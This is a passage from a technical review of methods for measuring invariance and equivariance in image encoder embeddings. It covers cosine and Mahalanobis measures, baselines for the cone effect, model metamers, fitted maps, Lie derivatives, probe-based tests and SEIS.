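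Kutluozen and colleagues point out that the measure also gives a low score to a factor faithfully encoded along a curve, because both the reverse probe and the definition behind it are linear. Hue, one of the factors in the four-axis study, could be encoded this way. Suppose an encoder places all hues evenly around a circle, so that a hue shift is a rotation. The reverse probe's R² is then only 0.30 if it receives the hue as a single number, but 1 if it receives the sine and cosine of the hue angle.

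## Invariance: how far the embedding moves

Invariance is the easiest of the four properties to measure because it doesn't require a probe. Researchers transform an input by a known amount and check how far its embedding moves. But the result depends on the distance measure and on how similar the embeddings of unrelated inputs already are, and either can change which of two encoders appears more invariant.

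### From two embeddings to one score

The measurement has four steps:

1. Run an input x through the frozen encoder to get f(x).
2. Transform the input by a chosen amount, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, and run the result through the same encoder to get f(Tx).
3. Calculate how similar or how distant the two embeddings are.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and many strengths of the transformation, and take the average.

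Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, measured how far embeddings move using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for most transformations, 256 altered versions of each. Brightness ranged from a quarter to five times the original, and rotations covered the full circle. The range matters because the final score is an average. An encoder whose embeddings barely move until the change becomes extreme can get the same score as one whose embeddings move steadily.

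The most common measure is cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embeddings. The four-axis study, *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025), defines invariance by the length of the difference between the original and transformed inputs' embeddings, ‖f(x) − f(Tx)‖, but measures it with cosine similarity.

Mahalanobis distance takes length into account and also corrects for the scale of each direction:

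d = √[(f(x) − f(Tx)) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(Tx))ᵀ]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much each number varies across inputs and which numbers vary together. Along any single direction, the formula divides the movement by the standard deviation of the embeddings in that direction, so stretching or shrinking a coordinate doesn't change the distance. For the toy encoder B and its stretched and shrunken versions, the cosine after brightening by 1.5 ranged from 0.03 to 0.96. The Mahalanobis distance is 5.2 for all three, because 1.5 is 5.2 times the standard deviation of brightness in ordinary inputs, which is 0.29.

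The correction gives a large weight to directions in which embeddings hardly vary, so small random movements there can dominate the distance. Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data. An embedding of 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, and if there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

A large distance also doesn't mean a probe will fail. The same brightening moves B's embedding by 5.2 standard deviations, but the class probe on B makes no mistakes. It moves the embedding of toy encoder D, which adds brightness to the class, by only 1.4 standard deviations, yet causes D's class probe to mislabel every cat.

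Ericsson and Gouk used both measures, but they calculated the cosine after subtracting the average embedding and rescaling with Σ. They trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, and altered the training pictures differently for each. They used crops and flips for the "spatial" encoder, colour changes and blur for the "appearance" encoder, and all of these for the "default" encoder. The two measures usually agreed on which encoder was the most invariant, but not always. For sheared photographs, the default and spatial encoders had almost identical distances (56.6 and 56.5) but cosine similarities of 0.11 and 0.26.

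### Why a raw similarity needs a baseline

Subtracting the average embedding matters because the embeddings of real encoders tend to point in roughly the same direction. Suppose encoder B had a third output that was always 10. A dog and a cat of medium brightness would then have the embeddings (1, 0, 10) and (−1, 0, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Brightening the dog by 1.5 would give (1, 3, 10), whose similarity to the original dog is 0.96. The brightened dog would therefore be less similar to the original dog than the cat is, even though 0.96 on its own looks like near-invariance. Subtracting the average embedding, (0, 0, 10), returns the similarities to −1 for the dog and cat and 0.316 for the original and brightened dog.

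In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how strong this effect is in practice by comparing the embeddings of 5,000 different photographs in pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.56 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 0.47 for CLIP's vision transformer. Even the least similar pair had a positive value in both encoders. The embeddings therefore lie in a narrow cone. In 512 dimensions, a cone with a width corresponding to a cosine of 0.56 covers less than 1/2⁵¹² of all directions.

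In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different inputs was 0.99. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide random layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, very probably increases the cosine similarity of two vectors if they have similar lengths and are not already almost parallel. Each further layer narrows the cone that contains the embeddings. In their simulations, networks without a non-linear step such as ReLU showed little of this effect.

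The cone also depends on the data. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) expect a narrower cone for medical images, which resemble each other more than everyday photographs do. Researchers should therefore take the baseline from the same kind of inputs they transform.

If s is the similarity after a transformation and b the average similarity of unrelated inputs, one simple correction is

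(s − b) / (1 − b)

This score equals 1 for an invariant encoder and 0 if the transformed picture is no more similar to its original than another random picture is. With the baselines of Liang and colleagues, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.91 for CLIP and 0.89 for the trained ResNet-18. For the untrained ResNet, 0.95 would be below the baseline.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), instead divide the score by the average distance or similarity between distinct inputs. They compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks built from rotation-equivariant layers. They trained ten copies of each on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and every copy classified more than 98% of test digits correctly. To compute the score, they compared the embeddings of eight rotations of a digit with the average of those embeddings.

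The networks with built-in equivariance were more invariant by both Euclidean distance and raw cosine similarity. But when Kvinge and colleagues divided the cosine similarity by its baseline, the ordinary networks were more invariant. The researchers suggest that built-in equivariance brings rotations of the same digit closer together, while ordinary networks are better at moving different digits apart. Which networks count as more invariant therefore depends on whether movement is measured in absolute terms or relative to the differences between inputs.

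The untrained networks in the same work had more stable class probabilities under rotation than either kind of trained network, although their embeddings moved more relative to the baseline. Kvinge and colleagues attribute the stable probabilities to insensitivity, since an untrained network gives much the same output for any input.

### Invariance to JPEG compression

For image encoders, the four-axis study measured invariance with JPEG compression, which divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rounds off fine detail in each, more coarsely at lower quality. The study drew the quality setting at random from the whole range, so the average covers both nearly perfect and very blocky copies.

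Supervised and masked encoders were less invariant to compression than contrastive ones. Plachouras and colleagues consider this consistent with the aim of contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of altered copies of an image together. They suggest that training on blurred and recoloured images made SimCLR more robust, even though its training did not include JPEG compression.

Larger ResNets were less invariant than smaller ones, but larger DINO encoders were more invariant. Supervised vision transformers that cut the image into larger patches were also more invariant, possibly because they retain less spatial detail. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 16 JPEG blocks, compared with four for a 16-by-16 patch.

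These are raw cosine similarities with no baseline from unrelated pictures, so part of the gap between two encoders could come from how narrow a cone each encoder's embeddings occupy. This is a serious problem when comparing training types, but cone width is less likely to explain the ResNet result. If deeper trained networks had narrower cones, as randomly initialized ones do, the larger ResNets should have scored higher, but they scored lower. For DINO, a narrower cone would push the score in the direction the study observed, and the encoders in that family also differ in training data.

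Kvinge and colleagues provide a partial check, because their comparison of four ResNet-type encoders on mirrored photographs included a baseline. SimCLR was clearly the most invariant by both distance and cosine. DINO ranked below SimCLR, and its rank relative to the two supervised encoders depended on the measure. They describe DINO as non-contrastive, while the four-axis study lists it as combining contrastive learning and distillation. The evidence linking contrastive training to greater invariance is therefore stronger for SimCLR than for the whole group.

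### Different inputs with the same activations

Testing an encoder with JPEG compression shows only whether it is invariant to JPEG compression, and it may also be invariant to changes that nobody thought to test. Another approach is to fix the embedding and search for other inputs that produce it. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if they look the same to a person. *MAME* (2025) recounts how they used metamers to learn that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor.

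Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built metamers for networks as follows:

1. Run a natural image or sound x through the network and record the activations a at one stage.
2. Start from white noise x′ and record its activations a′ at the same stage.
3. Change x′ a little at a time, without changing the network, to reduce the error ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖.
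4. Accept the result only if its activations match those of x far better than the activations of two random natural inputs match each other, and if the network puts both in the same class.

Step 4 includes a baseline of unrelated pairs, which the JPEG test lacks. In a network that processes its input stage by stage, a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, but earlier stages can still differ.

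The researchers then asked people to classify the metamers. If people and the network had the same invariances, a metamer of a dog photograph would still look like a dog to people. In the vision experiments, about 20 participants each chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. The metamers came from five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the originals, but people's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as the natural photographs.

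For hearing, the researchers trained two networks to identify spoken words, both with a fixed simulation of the inner ear as their first stage. Twenty participants heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Their accuracy also fell sharply for late-stage metamers, which sounded like noise.

The result doesn't depend on training with labels. Feather and colleagues repeated the vision test with four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR, and people's recognition again approached chance at the final stages. SimCLR is therefore relatively invariant to JPEG compression, which usually leaves a picture recognisable to people, and also invariant to changes that make a picture unrecognisable to them.

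The other vision networks in the study also generally mislabelled late metamers from a standard ResNet-50, even though most of these networks could classify ordinary photographs. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of hearing networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers as the other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are peculiar to a single network. Networks that do the same task can therefore differ in which changes leave their activations unchanged, which is consistent with the null-space argument.

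Adversarial training, in which the training inputs contain small changes designed to cause errors, made metamers easier to recognise in both vision and hearing, but those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural inputs. Resistance to such changes did not account for the improvement. Two modified versions of the vision network AlexNet were equally resistant, but metamers were much more recognisable for the one designed to reduce the distortion from skipping pixels.

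The test has several limits. An encoder that copied its input unchanged would pass, since all its metamers would look like the original. The search is also approximate and may find some kinds of metamers more easily than others; metamers became somewhat more recognisable when the search favoured smooth images. It also starts from noise, so it can end far from any natural input. Metamers therefore prove that certain invariances exist, but they can't be used to predict how an embedding will respond to brightening a photograph.

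Later work supports the idea of network-specific invariances. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched one picture to several networks at once. Late metamers from a group of four convolutional networks became recognisable, while those from a group of four standard vision transformers did not. Some improvement is expected because a picture that must match four networks can differ from the original in fewer ways. They judged recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures instead of human participants.

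In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained classifiers on 1,008 generated images. They optimised each image until two of the classifiers confidently assigned it to different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between those two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with it. The majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

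The average is at chance by design, because whenever one classifier of a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. None of the four classifiers did better than the rest, which the design did not guarantee. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Encoders matched on accuracy

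Kvinge and colleagues compared two kinds of network that had about the same accuracy on handwritten digits. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024; first released in 2023) compares encoders chosen for their similar accuracy on ImageNet. It pairs a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network of about the same size. Both supervised versions score 85.5% on ImageNet. The CLIP versions, which learned from the same 400 million captioned images, score 67.0% and 66.3% in a zero-shot test, which matches pictures to class names without training a classifier.

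The researchers zoomed in on the centre of each picture, moved the crop sideways, or changed the resolution from the usual 224 pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Enlarged 2× | Enlarged 3× | Moved 100 pixels | 112 pixels | 336 pixels | 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 85.5 | 70.6 | 54.8 | 82.6 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 74.5 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | 85.5 | 78.3 | 68.5 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
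| CLIP ViT | 67.0 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 62.2 | 39.1 | 65.4 | 51.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 66.3 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 18.9 |

The two supervised models start level but end almost 14 points apart when the images are three times larger. Moving the crop hardly separates them. The two CLIP models stay close under enlargement but respond very differently to changes in resolution. ConvNeXt is 12 points ahead at 112 pixels and 33 points behind at 640.

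The two CLIP encoders also averaged the same accuracy, 72.2%, when Vishniakov and colleagues trained linear probes, the usual test of frozen embeddings, for 19 other tasks. One encoder's loss of most of its zero-shot accuracy at high resolution therefore could not be predicted from average probe accuracy.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model size. The supervised ConvNeXt kept its advantage on enlarged pictures at all four sizes tested. But among the next larger CLIP encoders, trained on two billion captioned images, ConvNeXt beat the transformer 50.6% to 41.4% at threefold enlargement, and the two were nearly level at 640 pixels.

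Vishniakov and colleagues call this property invariance, but they measured how stable accuracy was, not how far the embeddings moved. The two measures can disagree, and accuracy can even rise, as it did for the supervised ConvNeXt at 336 pixels. Some of the drop in accuracy under enlargement occurs because a threefold enlargement leaves only about a ninth of the original view. But both encoders received the same crops, so this doesn't explain the gap between them.

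A newer comparison, *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), has the same limitation. It includes three convolutional classifiers with accuracies of 99.5% or 99.6% on its ImageNet test. Their relative robustness to a filter that keeps only fine detail was 0.800, 0.600 and 0.515. Because the accuracies are so close to 100%, the ImageNet test may be too easy to show real differences in ability.

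Ericsson and Gouk's spatial and appearance encoders share an architecture and a training set, and linear probes predict athletes' joint positions about equally well from both, with an R² of 0.24 and 0.25 respectively. The table shows the cosine similarity between each encoder's centred and rescaled embeddings before and after changes in hue and rotation, along with three probe results.

| Encoder | Similarity, hue | Similarity, rotation | Athletes' joints, R² | Flower type, accuracy | Facial landmarks, R² |
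|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 83% | 0.47 |
| Spatial | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Appearance | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.68 |
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 21% | 0.24 |

The two encoders are tied on the joints task, but the appearance encoder's embeddings barely change with hue and change almost completely under rotation, while the spatial encoder's change strongly with hue and much less under rotation. However, both encoders do badly on the joints task, and they are not tied on the others.

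### When invariance is unwanted

The same table shows that encoders do poorly on tasks that depend on a property they are invariant to. Colour helps to tell flowers apart, and the appearance encoder, which is almost invariant to hue, classifies them no better than an untrained network. Finding facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, requires information about position, and the spatial encoder, which is the most invariant to rotation, does this worse than the untrained network.

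An embedding can move very little when a colour changes and still move in a way that a probe can detect. Ericsson and Gouk also trained non-linear probes to predict the known colours in computer-drawn scenes. Probes on the appearance encoder predicted the spotlight's colour with an R² of only 0.22, compared with 0.91 for the spatial encoder, but they predicted the background's colour with an R² of 0.88.

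Someone who doesn't know which tasks will come up can join several embeddings end to end. With the default, spatial and appearance embeddings combined, probes classified 81% of flowers correctly and predicted facial landmarks with an R² of 0.65, close to the best single encoder on each task. Joining three separately trained default encoders also tripled the embedding's length but gave an R² of only 0.52 on landmarks, so length alone doesn't explain the gain on that task.

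## Equivariance: whether the movement follows a rule

Brightening a medium-bright dog picture by 1.5 moves its embedding equally far in toy encoders B, C and E, with a cosine similarity of 0.316 between the old and new embeddings. But the old embedding and the size of the change determine the new embedding only in B and C. Equivariance tests measure this predictability. They differ mainly in how much they assume about the rule T' that turns the old embedding into the new one.

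### When a rule can exist

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives an exact condition. A rule exists when inputs that share an embedding still share one after the transformation:

if f(x₁) = f(x₂), then f(Tx₁) = f(Tx₂)

E breaks this condition because it gives a slightly dark picture and a slightly bright one the same embedding, but gives them different embeddings after both are brightened. If the condition holds for every transformation in a family, the rules also combine correctly, so applying T₁ and then T₂ to the input produces the same embedding as applying T₁' and then T₂' to the original embedding.

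An encoder can discard information and meet the condition, provided the transformation never moves discarded information into the part the encoder keeps. In Sun's example, the input has two parts, u and v, the encoder keeps only u, and the transformation swaps u and v. After the swap, the embedding equals v, which the encoder had discarded, so no rule can predict the new embedding from the original one, even though a probe reads u perfectly from the original.

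An encoder that discards nothing always has a rule for how its representation changes when the input is transformed, but that rule may be very complicated. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required the rule, T', to be simple.

### Fitting a map between embeddings

Lenc and Vedaldi chose one transformation g at a time, such as a rotation of 45 degrees, and looked for a matrix A and a vector b that predict its effect on every image. They minimised

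λR(A) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(gxᵢ), Af(xᵢ) + b)

where ℓ is the prediction error, R penalises complicated matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty made a large difference. For HOG, the older descriptor based on edge directions, the map had about a million coefficients and only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The best method allowed each output to depend on only five inputs. Rotating an image by 180 degrees just reorders HOG's entries, and this sparse method found the reordering exactly, while least squares and ridge regression missed it. A poor fit can therefore result from the fitting method even when the encoder follows an exact rule.

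They then tested AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. They transformed each photograph, used a fitted map to undo the change in one layer's activations, and passed the result to the remaining layers. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified. It misclassified 43% of untransformed photographs.

| Transformation | No map | Map at first convolutional layer | Map at fifth convolutional layer |
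|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirroring | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Upside-down flip | 75 | 43 | 51 |
| Rescaling | 61 | 45 | 50 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 75 | 44 | 53 |

The "no map" column is a baseline that leaves the activations unchanged. For mirrored photographs, the fitted map improves accuracy very little, because the network was already close to invariant. For upside-down photographs, it recovers most of the lost accuracy, and all of it at the first layer. Lenc and Vedaldi's figures also show a clear improvement for rescaling, although their text groups it with mirroring as a case where a map doesn't help.

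From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps trained to reduce classification errors led to far fewer errors than maps fitted by sparse regression, even though the sparse regression maps reproduced the activations more closely.

Researchers still use fitted maps. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) fits them layer by layer to networks trained on small photographs, and finds left-right equivariance stronger than up-down equivariance in every case. Mirrored photographs look like ordinary ones, while upside-down photographs usually don't, so handling mirrored images well is more useful to a network. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fits both an unrestricted linear map and a pure rotation to DINOv2 embeddings, and compares them with a baseline that always predicts the average embedding. A negative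 score means that the best rotation does worse than this baseline, which is evidence against a rotation but doesn't rule out other linear rules, such as stretching.

### Measuring very small changes

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, start from a rule that they specify in advance. They transform the input by a tiny amount t, run the network, undo the effect that the rule predicts, and measure how quickly the result drifts as t grows:

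Lf(x) = d/dt [T'₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

This is the Lie derivative, Lf(x), which is zero if the network follows the rule exactly, because the two changes cancel. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs.

The derivative obeys the chain rule, so the researchers could split a network's total error into contributions from its layers. They traced much of it to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the detail it represents. For example, a pattern that repeats nine times across ten sample points looks the same as a pattern that repeats once in the opposite direction. When the true pattern moves right by a fraction of a pixel, the sampled pattern moves left nine times as far. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss this error.

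Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers and found that more accurate ones had a smaller equivariance error under shifts, rotations and shears. At a given accuracy, convolutional networks and vision transformers didn't differ significantly. For class scores, the researchers set T' to "no change", so the result links accuracy to invariance, meaning how little the scores change. The trend runs across models of very different accuracy and concerns tiny geometric changes, so it doesn't imply that two equally accurate encoders will respond alike to a large hue shift.

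Under mild conditions, a derivative of zero everywhere would also guarantee equivariance to large changes. Real networks never reach zero, and a small local error does not establish whether a network is equivariant to large changes. The models were also less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images.

### Predicting the parameter and the new embedding

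Plachouras and colleagues trained probes to find the rule. Let z be the embedding before the transformation, z' the embedding after it, and P the transformation's parameter. For parameter equivariance, a probe g receives both embeddings side by side and predicts the parameter:

L = ℓ(g(z ⊕ z'), P)

For representation equivariance, a different probe receives the old embedding and p', an expanded version of the parameter, and predicts the new embedding:

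L = ℓ(z', g(z, p'))

On images, DINO was notably poor at recovering hue shifts but competitive on saturation and brightness. SimCLR was weak on hue and saturation but competitive on brightness. Both methods are trained to produce similar embeddings for copies of an image with altered colours, so a loss of colour information is a natural explanation. It doesn't explain why SimCLR remained competitive on brightness, since its colour distortions include brightness changes.

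Supervised ResNets and vision transformers were among the worst encoders for predicting absolute colour values, but not for predicting the colour shift between two pictures. The gap between single-layer and multilayer probes was also much smaller for shifts. The colour change between two pictures can therefore be easier to recover from an encoder's representations than the colour of either picture.

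Larger encoders did worse at parameter recovery in the ResNet and DINO families. Supervised vision transformers showed no consistent pattern, except that the large versions were worse on brightness regardless of patch size.

The encoders ranked differently on representation equivariance. Contrastive encoders did best, and encoders that were more informative about colour tended to do worse. Larger encoders again generally scored lower, except for DINO under brightness shifts. Plachouras and colleagues suggest that larger encoders have more complex embedding spaces.

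The probe may contribute to the effect of scale. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, so its predictions lie in a space of at most 512 dimensions. That is enough for ResNet-18's embeddings but not for ResNet-50's, which have 2,048 dimensions. This limit can't fully explain the effect, because ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have embeddings of the same length, and SimCLR did well with 2,048 dimensions.

The single-layer version can only add a displacement that is proportional to the parameter and identical for every image. This matches the rule of toy encoder B but not that of C, where the same brightening moves the representations of dogs and cats in opposite directions.

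### Copying the old embedding

An invariant encoder can have high representation equivariance without having a useful rule. Its representation does not change when the input is transformed, so a probe that copies the original representation makes a perfect prediction. *EquiMod* (Devillers and Lefort, 2022), which introduces a method for training equivariant encoders, warns that its training could collapse into this trivial case.

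The score of a copying probe is easy to calculate. It is the average cosine similarity between z and z', which is exactly how Plachouras and colleagues measure invariance. If c is this similarity and r the similarity between the trained probe's prediction and the true new embedding, one way to express the gain is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose one encoder has c = 0.95 and r = 0.96, and another has c = 0.60 and r = 0.90. The first has the higher raw score, but its probe removes only a fifth of the gap that copying leaves, while the second encoder's probe removes three quarters.

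Another baseline is a probe that predicts the average direction for every input. If b is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of unrelated pictures, this probe scores about √b. Liang and colleagues measured a b of 0.56 for a ResNet-18, so the probe would score 0.75 there without using the picture or the parameter. A narrow cone of embeddings can therefore raise representation equivariance as well as apparent invariance.

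The four-axis study describes neither baseline, so contrastive encoders may lead on representation equivariance either because their embeddings follow a clearer rule or because they move less. SimCLR's other results favour the second explanation for hue and saturation. If an encoder hardly reacts to a colour shift, the new embedding should be easy to predict and the shift hard to recover, and the study found both. This would also explain why encoders with more colour information scored lower, since their embeddings have more movement to predict. A copying probe would also score highly on Ericsson and Gouk's default contrastive encoder, which had a centred similarity of 0.93 after hue changes.

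The second reading is not proven. The study measured invariance with JPEG compression but not with colour shifts, so it doesn't report c for the transformations where it reports r. Calculating c would only require comparing embeddings that the researchers had already extracted.

Retrieval tests reduce the reward for copying. *LEPA* (2026), a study of satellite images, makes 256 altered versions of each image and ranks their embeddings by similarity to the predicted embedding. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct version, so a correct version in first place earns 1 and one in fourth place earns 0.25. A fully invariant encoder gives all 256 versions the same embedding, so copying would have a cosine similarity of 1 but an average score of about 0.02 if ties are broken at random. Further training of the predictor, with the encoder frozen, raised its score to 0.8.

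A score based only on geometry can also overrate a rule. Sun found that, on one common geometric measure, a random rotation of the embedding could score higher against a true hue change than a fitted rule, yet completely destroy the behaviour of the classifier that used the result. Passing the predicted embedding to a classifier, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, catches this failure.

### What parameter recovery shows

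An invariant encoder cannot pass the parameter test, so an encoder that passes must retain some information about the transformation. This is a weak requirement because, as Devillers and Lefort point out, any encoder that always gives different inputs different embeddings is sensitive to transformations, even if it doesn't respond in an orderly way.

For example, suppose an encoder outputs two numbers. The first is the picture's brightness. The second is +1 if an even number of pixels are brighter than mid-grey and −1 if the number is odd. A probe can recover a brightness shift perfectly by subtracting the old first number from the new one. But whether the second number changes sign depends on how many pixels cross the threshold, and the embedding doesn't contain that information. Parameter equivariance is therefore perfect, even though no rule can predict the new embedding from the old one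 and the size of the shift.

A probe can also predict the shift well without comparing the two embeddings. Suppose toy encoder B's original pictures have brightness values between −0.5 and 0.5, and the random shifts range from −1.5 to 1.5. A linear probe that receives only the new embedding, z', accounts for 90% of the variance in the shift, because a very bright picture has almost certainly been brightened. Training a control probe on z' alone would show how much the comparison with z adds.

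### Why hue needs a circular target

Parameter prediction has an additional problem for hue shifts, because the two ends of the study's range, −0.5 and 0.5, produce the same picture apart from rounding. PyTorch's *torchvision.transforms.functional.adjust hue*, a documentation page for the image library the study used, confirms that both values give complementary colours. The probe then receives the same pair of embeddings with target values at opposite ends of the range.

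The regression target is therefore discontinuous. Shifts of 0.49 and −0.49 produce colours only about 7 degrees apart on the wheel, but their targets differ by 0.98. If a probe can't distinguish the two cases, it minimises squared error by predicting a value near 0, which means almost no shift, even though the true shift is close to the largest possible.

An encoder with an ideal representation of hue can do badly on this test. Suppose it places each hue on a circle, so that a hue shift is a rotation, and the hues of the pictures are spread evenly around the wheel. A given shift moves red, green and blue pictures in three different directions. No weighted sum of the old and new coordinates predicts the shift, so the best single-layer probe has an R² of 0. A multilayer probe can compute the angle between the two points, but using a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of that angle would give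 an R² of only 0.61 against the single-number target. Predicting the sine and cosine instead would remove the problem.

The wrap-around also affects the prediction of new embeddings. Parameters of −0.5 and 0.5 should give the same prediction, but a single-layer probe can do this only by ignoring the parameter.

Every encoder had the same target, so the discontinuity alone doesn't explain why DINO and SimCLR did worse than the others. It could still change the ranking, because it penalises encoders more if they represent hue as a circle. The poor DINO and SimCLR scores are therefore weaker evidence of lost hue information than they appear.

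The features of a frozen visual encoder can follow a rule as an object's hue changes. Sun treated hue as a circle and measured how the features move over a full turn. Components that complete one or two cycles per turn made up 84% to 88% of the movement, and they rotated in nearly the same planes for objects of different shapes. Rules built from this structure predicted the features of newly rendered pictures with a relative error of 0.17% to 0.40%, less than a tenth of the error from copying.

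In some tests, a single linear rule for all starting colours failed, but a local rule that depended on the current hue succeeded. On one measure of this regularity, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868, which suggests that much of it comes from the pictures and the architecture rather than from training.

### SEIS: matching patterns across the image grid

SEIS, short for subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores, dates from February 2026 and requires neither a guess about T' nor a trained probe. It compares the activations of one layer before and after a transformation:

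1. Run a batch of images and their transformed copies through the network. In a convolutional network, each image gives several channels of numbers, all laid out on the same grid.
2. Reshape each set of activations into a table with one row per grid location and one column for every combination of image and channel.
3. Keep the main directions in each table, which together account for 99% of its variance.
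4. Find a weighted combination of locations in the first table and another in the second whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. Repeat for further, independent pairs. The resulting values are the canonical correlations.

The equivariance score is high if a linear change of coordinates aligns the two sets of activations, while the invariance score is high only if they already match. If rotating a picture also rotates its activations, the equivariance score should therefore be high and the invariance score low. Comparing the two scores helps distinguish information that has moved from information that has disappeared, since cosine similarity can drop in either case.

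The developers applied random geometric changes, such as rotations and shifts, to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives results for three networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Equivariance, first layers | Equivariance, output | Invariance, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 0.36 | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |

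Convolutional networks were strongly equivariant to spatial transformations in their early layers and became less so with depth, while invariance appeared in the late layers. Among them, EfficientNet-B0 kept fairly high equivariance throughout and reached the highest invariance, 0.28. The transformer's equivariance rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and then fell, and it developed little invariance at any depth. The MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without convolution or attention, became steadily more equivariant with depth.

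Training on geometrically altered images raised both invariance and equivariance. In a network that labels every pixel, invariance at the narrowest layer rose from about 0.09 to 0.18. Equivariance in an early layer of the decoder, which rebuilds the full-size picture, rose from about 0.44 to 0.63. A network trained to classify images and label pixels at the same time also scored higher on both measures than networks trained for either task alone. Invariance can therefore increase without reducing equivariance. Removing or scrambling the transformer's information about patch positions lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47, with hardly any effect on invariance.

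Schlesinger and colleagues found a gap in SEIS when they tested it on a steerable network, which is built so that rotating the input rotates the grid of activations and mixes the channels according to a known rule. SEIS detected the rotation of the grid but classed the mixing of channels as destroyed information, although the network was exactly equivariant. This happened because mixing channels scrambles the columns of the table, and canonical correlations rely on each column of the first table corresponding to the same column of the second.

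Unrelated images give a baseline of 0.136 for equivariance and 0.077 for invariance. The transformer's invariance of 0.03 to 0.06 is below this baseline, but the two figures come from different networks and may not be comparable. SEIS needs a spatial grid, so it can't measure the single pooled vector that most probes receive.

### Mutual information and CKA

Schlesinger and colleagues proposed two tests that make fewer assumptions about the rule. The first uses normalised mutual information, which measures how far two quantities determine each other:

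NMI(Y, Y') = 2I(Y; Y') / (H(Y) + H(Y'))

Y is the representation of the original input, and Y' is the representation of the transformed input. H is the number of bits of information in each, and I is the number of bits they share. The score is 1 if each representation fully determines the other.

To calculate it exactly, the researchers used all 65,536 possible 4 by 4 images with black or white pixels. They compared the Sobel-X filter, which responds to horizontal changes in brightness, with the Laplacian, which treats the horizontal and vertical directions alike. To simplify each filter's output, they set each value to one of two levels and summed the values within each quarter of the image.

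| Rotation | Sobel-X | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |
| 180 degrees | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 270 degrees | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |

A quarter turn makes horizontal changes vertical, and Sobel-X barely responds to vertical changes, so its outputs before and after the turn share only 1.27 of 6.49 bits. A half turn reverses the sign of its output, which counts as a rule under the test even though the sign change isn't specified in advance.

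Exact equivariance means that Y' = T'Y. If T' can be reversed, Y and Y' determine each other, so neither leaves any uncertainty about the other and the score must be 1. A score below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance, at least for reversible transformations such as quarter turns.

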